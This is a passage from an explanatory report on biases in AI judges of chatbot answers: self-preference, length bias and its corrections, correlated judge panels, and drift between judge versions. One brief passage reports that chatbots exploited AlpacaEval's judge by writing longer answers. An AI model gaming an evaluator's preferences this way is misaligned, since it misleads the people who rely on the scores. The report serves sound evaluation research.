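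The study also used natural pairs in which the final answers matched but only one answer showed its sources. Two people checked 200 of these pairs, and both rated the answers equivalent in 183. Assuming equivalence in the other 17 would have been wrong, or at least open to dispute. A small human check like this takes much less work than labelling every comparison.

### Changing the judge or planting errors

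When an evaluator can't rewrite the answers, comparing several judges on the same answers can cancel quality instead. Awuni and colleagues used this to measure family preference:

family preference = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other judges

Both terms use the same answers, so answer quality cancels out. All four model families showed a preference for their own family, between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. The more obvious comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and its support for other families, mostly reflected which family wrote better answers. It made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, although the corrected figure was 7.6 points for both.

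This method measures only differences between judges. If all the judges favour long answers equally, that bias cancels along with quality.

Agreement bias can be partly measured without human labels. An evaluator can test whether a judge sides with the user by changing who holds an opinion, as in the experiment with the bet. Testing whether the judge approves bad work requires answers known to be bad, which the evaluator can create by planting errors in good answers or by including false statements, as Xu and colleagues did. The share of planted errors that a judge catches may not match its specificity on natural mistakes, which can be much harder to spot.

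### Limiting the effect of irrelevant changes

Bias-bounded evaluation starts by measuring how much irrelevant changes move a judge's scores. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) then adjust the scores so that such changes rarely move them by more than a chosen amount, rather than trying to estimate a bias and subtract it.

The evaluator has the judge score a set of answers, then makes random changes that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting an answer, and has the judge score the set again. The distance between the two sets of scores is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The evaluator repeats this for many random changes and calculates the root-mean-square distance, S. The method can then pull all scores towards a central value, which multiplies every difference between scores by a factor α below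 1, and it adds random noise from a normal distribution.

The guarantee is that an irrelevant change will move the adjusted scores by more than a tolerance τ with probability at most δ. It requires

α × S × √(2/δ) < τ

If δ is 1%, the square root is about 14, so the measured effect after shrinking must be less than a fourteenth of the tolerance. The proof splits the 1% equally between the risk that the irrelevant change has an unusually large effect and the risk that the noise is unusually large. It bounds the first risk with Markov's inequality and the second with a standard result for normal distributions.

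The formula sets a maximum amount of noise, which falls as the measured effect rises, so a judge that is more sensitive to irrelevant changes gets less noise. With 500 scores, a tolerance of 0.5 and δ of 1%, the noise can have a standard deviation of up to 0.010 if the effect after shrinking is 0.01, but only 0.002 if the effect is 0.03. Any smaller amount also satisfies the guarantee, and noise on average moves the two sets of scores further apart, so for a sensitive judge the shrinking makes the guarantee possible.

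Shrinking the scores doesn't correct a ranking, though. Suppose one system is truly better by 0.2 points, but the judge lowers its score by 0.3 because of its formatting, so it ranks lower. Multiplying all scores by 0.1 reduces the true difference to 0.02 and the formatting effect to 0.03. The formatting effect is now well within the tolerance, but the better system still ranks lower.

Feuer and colleagues tested four older judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult questions. With a tolerance of 0.5 and δ of 1%, the adjusted scores correlated 61–99% with the original rankings. A high correlation means the method preserved the original ranking, including any bias in it.

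The guarantee applies only to the set of answers tested and to the kinds of change the evaluator measured, plus any others with no larger effect. An unmeasured bias with a larger effect can exceed the tolerance more often than δ allows. A measured bias can too, if the evaluator tried too few changes and underestimated S. The guarantee also doesn't cover accuracy, and Feuer and colleagues don't claim that the scores match human opinion.

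The formal definition also covers changes to only one answer at a time, but a length bias can affect every answer from a long-winded system. If the bias shifts all 500 scores by the same amount, the total distance is √500 (about 22) times the distance for a single answer.

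## When does correcting for length remove real quality?

A length correction removes real quality when the extra words in longer answers make them better, for example by adding a worked step or an important exception. The correction estimates how much a judge's preference rises with length and subtracts that amount, whatever caused the rise. This is right if length and true quality are unrelated among the answers being compared, but it does more harm the more closely they are related.

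### Predicting the result at equal length

The best-known correction belongs to AlpacaEval, a test in which a version of GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

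P(judge prefers the model's answer) = σ( model term + length coefficient × tanh(length difference / s) + question term )

Here σ is the logistic function from the first section, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. Because tanh levels off, a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The question term allows for some instructions being harder than others for the baseline. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over all the instructions, which doesn't require running the judge again.

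The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to game. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate rose from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed, while its corrected win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with people's votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Dubois and colleagues give each model one overall strength, adjusted only for question difficulty, rather than a separate quality for every answer. This lets them estimate a length coefficient from the verdicts alone. The coefficient therefore shows whether the judge favours a model more on the questions where its answers are longer.

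Suppose a model's answers are longer than the baseline's on half the questions and equally long on the rest. The judge prefers the model 70% of the time on the first half and 50% on the second, so the raw win rate is 60% and the length-corrected rate is about 50%. The same verdicts could arise in two ways. If the judge favors longer answers regardless of quality, 50% is the better figure. But if the model's answers are longer because they include more useful content, the judge may be right and the correction has removed a real advantage.

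Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the truncated answers lost and the full-length ones won, the formula treated the difference as an effect of length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

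### Objections to the equal-length question

A length-corrected score can still depend on how much a model writes. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gave one model different length targets, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. This variation might be leftover bias, or some lengths might really suit the questions better. According to the study, many questions have no clear expected length, so it is hard to say what a fair comparison would be.

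Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length is only a surface feature. They divide perceived quality into the amount of information in an answer and its "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency. With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times did worse than the original, and so did answers full of broad, unrelated details.

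Hu and colleagues compare each answer with a baseline answer in the same length range instead of using a regression, so they don't have to predict the judge's verdict at equal length. A model still gets no credit for useful information that takes more words, because a thorough answer is compared only with other long answers.

A positive length coefficient can show that longer responses won more often than the models' overall strengths would predict, but not that the extra length was worthless. Katoch and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.163, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268, and concluded that judges prefer longer responses "irrespective of content quality", which the coefficient can't show. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) likewise treats a model's drop under length control as a measure of how much of its score was due to length rather than quality, which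 is true only if the longer answers weren't better.

Length control is still in use. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports scores on Arena-Hard-v2, a set of difficult chatbot questions, both with and without the benchmark's built-in length control.

### Style adjustments on public leaderboards

Leaderboards based on people's votes use similar corrections. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four features to the site's rating formula: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. They divided the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens (short chunks of text) matter more between two short answers than between two long ones.

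Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The researchers warned that length might correlate with real substance, as when a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning problem makes an answer both longer and better.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

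The loading-time adjustment shows how a correction can remove credit for real quality. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. But extended thinking also makes models slower, and the thinking versions of Claude did better in head-to-head votes on the harder prompts. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from a tie for second place to seventh. Some of that fall may reflect lost credit for better answers, though the model came third with all three adjustments together.

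The right adjustment can also differ between tasks. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the ranking of search-based answers would show unadjusted scores by default, because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without the adjustment.

### Where the correction helped and where it hurt

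Xu and colleagues tested corrections on data where they could check the result. They started with the artificial answers described earlier, in which elaboration had almost no relation to quality. Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts identified 50% of the five best answers in a set before the correction and 82% after it. The other four cheap judges with a strong length bias gained 20 to 27 percentage points, although only Llama and one other judge had enough data for a significant result.

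Even under these ideal conditions, correcting a judge that didn't favour length made its results worse. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred plain answers, the share fell from 93% to 87%. For a simulated judge with no bias, it fell from 86% to 79%, because the estimated bias was partly noise.

Results on existing datasets were mixed. In LLMBar's adversarial subsets, which include Neighbor and Manual, the worse answer is superficially appealing. SummEval contains machine-written summaries with human scores, and Nectar contains sets of seven answers that GPT-4 ranked.

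| Data | Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Neighbor | Agreement with people | 58% | 86% |
| LLMBar, Manual | Agreement with people | 63% | 80% |
| LLMBar, Natural | Agreement with people | 94% | 93% |
| SummEval | Share of the best summaries found | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar | Share of GPT-4's top two answers found | 58% | 52% |

In Neighbor, the GPT-4o-mini judge chose the longer answer in 40% of pairs, while people did so in only 13%. In Natural, the judge chose the longer answer in 55% of pairs and people did in 56%, so there was almost nothing to correct.

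The LLMBar gains are weaker evidence for length correction than they look, because Xu and colleagues used the human labels to fit the correction. The fitted formula could therefore reflect the fact that shorter answers usually win in those labels. Always choosing the shorter answer, without using the judge at all, would agree with people on about 87% of the Neighbor pairs, slightly more than the corrected judge did. The result confirms that the judge's preference for length was misplaced on these pairs, but an evaluator without labels couldn't have made this correction.

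On SummEval, people tended to give longer summaries higher scores, so correcting for length removed some real quality. This result covers only 20 articles. The Nectar result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 supplied the "true" ranking and favors detail, so the correction reduced agreement with that ranking. This drop may or may not reflect a loss of real quality.

### The point where benefit turns to harm

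Correcting for length can make a judge's scores more accurate or less accurate. Suppose a judge overrates elaborate answers by 0.6, and these answers are truly better than plain ones by 0.3 on average. The verdicts show a gap of 0.9, and the correction removes nearly all of it. Elaborate answers go from being overrated by 0.6 to being underrated by about 0.3, so the correction helps. If they were truly better by 1.0, the correction would underrate them by about 1.0, a larger error than the original bias of 0.6.

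Xu and colleagues simulated this by varying the correlation between quality and elaboration. The benefit of correcting for length fell steadily as the correlation rose and eventually became a loss. In their standard set-up, with a length bias of 1 and 30 answers, the turning point was a correlation of about 0.50. It was 0.22 with a bias of 0.5, and 0.60 with a bias of 3. A strong bias does more harm if left uncorrected, so correcting it remains worthwhile even when length is a better indicator of quality. The turning point was also 0.22 with only 15 answers.

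These figures don't provide a rule for when to apply the correction. The turning point depends on the size of the bias, which can't be determined from the verdicts, and measuring the correlation requires trusted quality scores.

### Letting a few trusted comparisons decide

Xu and colleagues propose a safeguard that needs trusted verdicts on only a small number of pairs. These verdicts come from people or from a stronger AI judge. The evaluator keeps the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does.

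The test of the safeguard used five judges and 60 sets of answers, with the trusted comparisons drawn 100 times from each set. This gave 6,000 decisions for each number of comparisons.

| Trusted comparisons | Useful corrections switched on | Harmful corrections switched on |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 of 6,000 |
| 10 | 34% | 0 of 6,000 |
| 20 | 49% | 0 of 6,000 |
| 40 | 59% | 0 of 6,000 |
| 60 | 51% | 0 of 6,000 |

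There were no errors in 6,000 decisions, but the 100 decisions for each set of answers are closely related, so the researchers count only the 60 sets as independent. The 95% upper limit on the share of sets with an error is therefore 6%, so the result doesn't prove that the error rate is almost zero.

The safeguard is cautious, which lowers accuracy where the correction is useful. In those cases, an evaluator that always used the correction would find 85% of the best answers. With the safeguard, it found 70% using ten trusted comparisons and 76% using 40.

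Forty comparisons from a strong AI judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's whole evaluation of one set. An evaluator can reuse the resulting decision for other sets if length and quality are related in a similar way there. But if the strong judge also overvalues detail, the safeguard may fail to apply a useful correction, so a few human verdicts are safer.

### When a preference for detail is a bias

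Whether a preference for detail is a bias depends on what the score is meant to measure. AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first because people showed a similar preference in the data they had analysed. They changed their approach after chatbots exploited the judge's preference in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

If the aim is to predict what readers prefer, a judge's preference for length is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds readers' own. In the *PRIMEAPE* data, for example, judges chose the longer response only 4.7 points more often than people did, but a correction that brought the judges down to 50% would remove 14.9 points. AlpacaEval matches Chatbot Arena more closely after length control, which suggests that its judge liked length more than readers did. It doesn't suggest that readers were indifferent to length, because the Arena votes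 include their own taste for it.

If the aim is to measure correctness, readers' preferences can be a bias too. Evaluators in *Style Over Substance* (2025) rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. The study recommends scoring qualities such as accuracy separately instead of merging them into one verdict. Separate scoring improved AI judges' evaluations, especially on factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve those of crowd workers.

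The same preference can look like good judgement on one dataset and bias on another. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges of answers about images. The judges tended to favour the more informative answer. They were right more than 65% of the time on the original data, where the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

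Testing extra content and extra words separately helps, as *Penalizing Length* (2025) does for automatic measures of translation quality. Someone evaluating chatbots could add correct information to some answers and only wordiness to others. Rewarding wordiness is a bias under almost any definition, but whether extra information makes an answer better depends on what the reader asked for. Stating the desired length in the question removes some of that uncertainty, because an overlong answer then fails part of the task.

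An evaluator who has human verdicts on a random sample of pairs can use prediction-powered inference, which doesn't require deciding how much of the judge's preference for longer responses is justified.

Without such labels, an evaluator can report results with and without the correction, as Arena does. In the pairwise model, the quality gap between two answers changes linearly with the assumed length bias, so an answer that is ahead with no correction and with the full correction is also ahead at every value in between. The true bias lies in that range if the judge doesn't penalise length and longer answers aren't worse on average. The second condition fails on data like LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, where the longer answer is usually worse.

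The same comparison gives a rough check on a leaderboard. On AlpacaEval, Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat both before length control (29.0% vs. 26.5%) and after it (40.4% vs. 36.6%), so their order probably doesn't depend on how much of the length effect is bias. But a Mistral-based model from Snorkel led Claude 3 Opus by 5.9 points before the correction and trailed it by 10.4 points afterwards. Which of those two is better depends on whether the Snorkel model's longer answers gave readers anything they wanted.

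## Do several biased judges give a safer answer than one?

Several judges give a safer answer than one if they make different mistakes. If they share a bias, a majority vote keeps it and can strengthen it. An evaluator can make better use of the same verdicts by giving a minority of judges a veto, or by combining a bound from each judge, but both methods depend on human labels.

### What a majority vote removes

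Suppose three judges each grade 80% of answers correctly and err independently, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is then right 89.6% of the time, because two or more judges rarely misgrade the same answer. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 generalises this to any group of independent voters who are each more likely to be right than wrong, where the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

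The theorem works in reverse when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. A typical judge in the programming-feedback study by Jain and colleagues rejected only 25% of bad items. Even if such judges erred independently, a majority vote would be more lenient than a single judge, rejecting 16% of bad items with three judges and only 5% with nine.

Averaging graded scores neither strengthens nor removes a shared bias. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, eleven scored the essays 23 to 189 points lower than people had, and one scored them 30 points higher. The average of all twelve would be 88 points too low. Repeated scoring by the same model made its scores steadier but didn't remove its bias.

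### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Judges' errors are usually correlated. A standard formula from survey sampling converts a number of correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = votes / (1 + (votes − 1) × average correlation between errors)

If the correlation is 0.5, ten votes are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than two. The formula describes how precise the votes' average is, not how often the majority is right.

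Repeated runs of one model add very little. In their July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from the same judge on each LLMBar pair. Each Qwen3 judge's errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 across runs, so five runs were worth at most 1.05 independent votes. Five runs of a MiniMax judge, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, were worth 1.3 to 1.4.

The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Voting changed its accuracy little, but that doesn't show that correlation held accuracy back. The judge was wrong more often than right, so independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to 44.5% with three votes and 43.1% with five. All the same-judge panels together give better evidence of correlation's effect. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, compared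 with 0.8 for predictions that used the measured correlation.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for simulated independent judges. On three other tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But an evaluator needs labels to identify the best judge, so a panel may still be a reasonable choice when there are none.

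Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Their shared mistakes leaned toward "contradiction", which made up about half of the wrong labels on the 51 items that every judge got wrong, but was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. A mixed panel of six frontier models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority was slightly less accurate, at 91.5% compared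 with 93.3% for the three frontier judges.

A low correlation between judges doesn't prove that a panel is sound. Hossain and colleagues simulated a blind spot shared by some of the judges, by reversing the correct labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias already favoured the other answer. The majority was then wrong more often, but the measured correlation fell and the panel's apparent worth rose from 3.4 to 6.0 independent votes.

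Whether a panel beats its best member depends on the task. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels shop products, a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of three language models never beat the most accurate judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points.

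Evaluators who count every vote as a separate observation will also overstate their certainty. Hossain and colleagues compared good and bad answers in repeated samples of 100 pairs from one category. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of the samples when they counted all ten judges' votes separately, but in 52% when they counted each pair once.

### Letting a minority overrule the majority

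When judges approve too readily, an objection is stronger evidence than an approval, so an evaluator can act on fewer objections. Jain and colleagues tried this with their 14 judges of programming feedback. Under majority rule, an item was classed as valid if at least eight judges approved it. For the six models with human labels, estimates of the share of valid feedback were off by as much as 14.8 points. Judge outputs without a usable label counted against an item, and repairing most of them cut the largest error to 4.8 points.

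Under a "minority veto", an item is treated as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges object. This cut the largest error to 2.8 points. Missing labels hardly affected the veto because it counts only explicit objections.

The veto still missed most of the bad items. Its specificity was 30.9%, compared with 19.2% for the majority, and its sensitivity was 95.5%. Out of 1,000 items, 75 of them bad, it would reject about 23 bad items and 42 good ones, so it would approve 935 items when 925 are good. These totals are close mainly because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If only 60% of a model's feedback were valid, a veto with the same error rates would estimate 85%.

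Choosing the threshold therefore requires human labels. The 14 judges unanimously approved only 58% of the valid items, partly because some labels were still missing, so letting any one judge veto an item could push the score as low as 56%. If rejection required all 14 to object, the score would be close to 100%, since they unanimously rejected only 2% of the invalid items. The verdicts alone don't show which threshold between these extremes gives the true figure of 92.5%. No threshold could catch the 26% of invalid items that every judge missed.

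Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four by comparing the results with human labels. They measured the error on the same six models, so 2.8 points is probably too low. In their appendix, they report an error of 4.4 points for models held out of the comparison, measured without the repairs. Ameur and colleagues conclude that a judge's error rates on one AI agent can't in general be applied to another, so the threshold may also fail on a new system.

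### Bracketing the truth between a lenient and a severe judge

The true rate of good answers is guaranteed to lie between a lenient judge's score and a severe judge's score if the lenient judge never rejects a good answer and the severe judge never approves a bad one.

The bracket can fail if the judges make both kinds of mistake. Take the lenient judge described by Lee and colleagues, which approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and add a severe judge that approves 70% of good answers and 5% of bad ones:

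| True rate | Lenient judge's score | Severe judge's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 8% | Both too high |
| 50% | 60% | 38% | Truth in between |
| 90% | 84% | 64% | Both too low |

The lenient judge's crossing point is 75% and the severe judge's is about 14%, so their scores bracket the true rate only when it lies between those two values. If each judge erred in only one direction, the crossing points would be 100% and 0%, and the scores would always bracket the true rate. The scores alone don't show whether they do. In the last row, 64% and 84% look like a plausible range, but the true rate is 90%.

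In Sunkavalli's essay scores, two judges whose averages fell on either side of the human average for one group of essays failed to do so for others. On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe, so the human average lay between theirs. On four sets of English essays, both models scored below the human graders, and Llama was the stricter of the two on two of those sets.

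Judges with opposing biases may also be scarce. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of the five judges, all except GPT-5.4, were more lenient than human experts.

Chen and colleagues provide a safer way to combine judges. For each judge, the evaluator uses limits on its error rates to calculate a range for the true rate, then keeps only the overlap between the ranges. Suppose the two judges in the table score 60% and 37.5%, and labels show that neither judge's error rates exceed those given above. The lenient judge's range is 43% to 67% and the severe judge's is 34% to 54%. Apart from sampling error, the true rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 43% and 54%.

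This result holds however closely the judges' mistakes are related. If the ranges don't overlap, at least one of the assumed limits is wrong, but an overlap doesn't prove that the limits are right. The evaluator also has to record which judge gave each verdict. In Chen and colleagues' toxicity data, this made the range roughly half as wide as recording only the number of votes.

A simpler bracket treats items that a judge approves on every run as certainly good and those it rejects on every run as certainly bad. Chen and colleagues call this assumption "rarely credible for LLMs". Kohli's nine judges were unanimously wrong on some items, which suggests that using different models wouldn't make the assumption safe.

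### Estimating error rates from repeated verdicts

Some methods estimate a judge's error rates without human labels, from how often its verdicts on the same answer agree. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, grades each answer ten times, and errs independently on each run. Good answers will get about nine approvals and bad ones about three, so the counts form two clusters. The evaluator can estimate the error rates from the clusters' positions and the true share of good answers from their sizes. In theory, three runs per answer are enough if Youden's J is positive. Without that assumption, the evaluator can't tell which cluster contains the good answers.

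The method fails when a judge repeats its mistakes. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 answers on all ten runs and rejects the other 400 on all ten. A model that assumes independent errors will estimate that the judge is almost perfect and that 60% of the answers are good. But the true rate could be 30%, if 300 of the approved answers are bad, or 90%, if 300 of the rejected answers are good. Both cases produce the same verdicts, and J is positive in both.

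Repeated runs of a real judge can add little independent information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, first posted in October 2025, had seven open models each decide ten times whether an answer matched a reference. On the half of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten runs carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent runs. The researchers also fitted a model that assumes the runs' errors are independent, using 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. Its 95% interval for the wrong-approval rate never contained the value calculated from human labels, and it underestimated the judge's total error every time.

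The study's alternative, a beta-binomial model, gives each answer its own probability of approval. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and they vary around the sensitivity for good answers and the wrong-approval rate for bad ones. Another parameter measures how strongly runs on the same answer are correlated. If that parameter is unknown, the model generally needs at least five runs per answer. J must still be positive.

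On the balanced data, the new model's intervals for the wrong-approval rate contained the right value in 19 of 21 cases, but they were 53 points wide on average. Its estimates of the true rate were accurate only for good judges: they were off by an average of 2.7 points when J was above 0.8 and 33.5 points when J was below 0.2.

Strong correlation remains a problem even when the model's assumptions are correct. In simulations with ten runs per answer, the judge's two error rates added up to 25 points. The model underestimated this total by 1.6 points when the correlation was 0.5 and by almost 19 when it was 0.9. At a correlation of 1, all runs on an answer agree, so the error rates can't be identified from any number of runs.

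Using different judges instead of repeated runs requires a similar assumption about how the judges' errors are related. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which assumes that judges err independently once the true label is fixed. The method was less accurate than a simple majority vote on the main dataset, where it was right 70.7% of the time, but 0.8 points more accurate than the vote on another.

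Medical researchers have the same difficulty when no perfect test exists. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five tests on 500 people, with four of the tests tending to err on the same people. Models that assumed all the tests erred independently gave biased estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when it is uncertain whether any exists, because doing so reduces precision only slightly. However, their models assume that the fifth test errs independently of the other four, and a panel of AI judges may have no such judge.

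Chen and colleagues prove that, without an assumption about how the judges' errors depend on one another, the verdicts alone are consistent with any true rate. The evaluator then has to rely on limits on the judges' error rates, and establishing those limits usually requires human labels.

A modest number of labels can greatly reduce bias in the estimated rate. In a simulation from the beta-binomial study with a J of 0.2, the model without labels overestimated the true rate by 21 points. With a random tenth of the items labelled, both the beta-binomial model and prediction-powered inference were approximately unbiased. The labels didn't make the model better at identifying which individual answers were good.

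## What goes wrong when people or methods discount for bias?

Knowing the direction of a bias isn't enough to discount for it safely. Someone who misjudges its size can become more and more certain of something false, and a correction that was accurate for one version of a judge can be wrong for the next. People often discount too little and sometimes too much, and they discount more readily when they dislike the conclusion.

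### The right direction but the wrong size

Liang's *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) includes an exercise about a biased news source that reports on whether A or B is true. The source receives an endless series of independent "a" and "b" signals. Three-quarters of them are a's if A is true, and three-quarters are b's if B is true. The source favours A, so it passes on every a but reports a share of the b's as a's. The reader knows this and is certain that the share is one half.

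The reader would expect b's to make up 1/8 of the reports (1/4 × 1/2) if A were true, and 3/8 (3/4 × 1/2) if B were true. A reported a is therefore 1.4 times as likely under A as under B (7/8 divided by 5/8), so each one multiplies the reader's odds on A by 1.4. A reported b is three times as likely under B as under A, so each one divides those odds by 3.

Now suppose that B is true and the source really hides a share h of the b's. The b's then make up 3/4 × (1 − h) of the reports. In the long run, the reader becomes certain of A if

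(share of a's) × ln 1.4 > (share of b's) × ln 3

This holds when b's make up less than ln 1.4 / ln 4.2, or about 23.4%, of the reports, which requires h to be above about 0.69. The reader then becomes certain of the falsehood, despite knowing the direction of the bias and discounting for it. If the source hides 80% of the b's, a typical run of 100 reports contains 85 a's and 15 b's. A reader who started from even odds would then think A about 180,000 times as likely as B.

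Discounting too much can also make the reader certain of the wrong answer. If A is true and the source is honest, 25% of the reports are b's. That is just above the 23.4% threshold, so the reader slowly becomes certain of B. This happens whenever A is true and the source hides less than about 6% of the b's.

| Truth | Share of b's hidden | b's among the reports | Reader becomes certain of |
|---|---|---|---|
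| B | 50% | 37.5% | B |
| B | 60% | 30% | B |
| B | 80% | 15% | A (false) |
| A | 50% | 12.5% | A |
| A | 0% | 25% | B (false) |

Assuming one half is harmless as long as the true share is between about 6% and 69%. Outside that range, more data makes the error worse, because the reader's belief settles on whichever hypothesis predicts the reports better (as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence), even if neither predicts them well. This follows from a theorem Berk proved in 1966.

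A reader who compared the reports with the predictions would sometimes notice the problem. If A is true and the source is honest, b's make up 25% of the reports, but the reader expected 12.5% under A or 37.5% under B. If B is true and the source hides five-sixths of the b's, however, they make up exactly 12.5%, as the reader expects under A, so no number of reports would reveal the mistake.

Admitting that the hidden share is unknown is safer. Suppose the reader starts with even odds and considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. If b's make up more than 25% of the reports, B must be true, because A can't produce that many. If they make up less than 25%, the reader's confidence in A settles at 75%, and more reports won't change it.

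The same arithmetic applies to an AI judge that approves every good answer and some bad ones. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot is right 75% or 25% of the time, and is sure the judge approves half of the bad answers. If the judge actually approves 80% of them, a chatbot that is right 25% of the time will have a raw score of 85%, and the evaluator will become certain that the chatbot is right 75% of the time. The Rogan–Gladen correction would go wrong in the same way, giving an estimate of 70%.

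### When the judge changes

Even an accurate measurement of a judge's bias can go out of date. Sunkavalli also compared five older models with newer ones on the Portuguese essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. The last column shows the average error that would remain if an evaluator kept using the old model's correction on the new model's scores. Some figures differ by a point because of rounding.

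| Change of judge | Old model's error | New model's error | Error after the old correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 | −71 |

A correction made for one model can reverse the bias of another. The old Nova model scored essays 148 points too low, so the correction adds 148 points. The new Nova model scores them only 23 points too low, so the same correction makes its scores 125 points too high.

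To catch such changes, *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the judge regularly score a fixed set of items with human labels. The items and labels never change, so a change in their scores must come from the judge, not the system under test. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the smallest shift needed about 100.

A fresh correction based on 100 essays removed the average error, but individual scores were still inaccurate. Across the judges, the typical error fell only from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, the correction cut the share of all essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%.

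One reason is that the bias varied between essays. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Adding a constant to every score therefore overrates the weak essays even more. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because an essay with an unluckily low human score will look overrated. In a check that avoids this artefact, the pattern appeared in two of four sets of English essays, while the third showed no clear pattern and the fourth showed the opposite.

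Newer judges aren't reliably stricter or more lenient than older ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) had three pairs of open models score machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of proposals chosen for calibration, but the difference on the wider pool could be due to chance.

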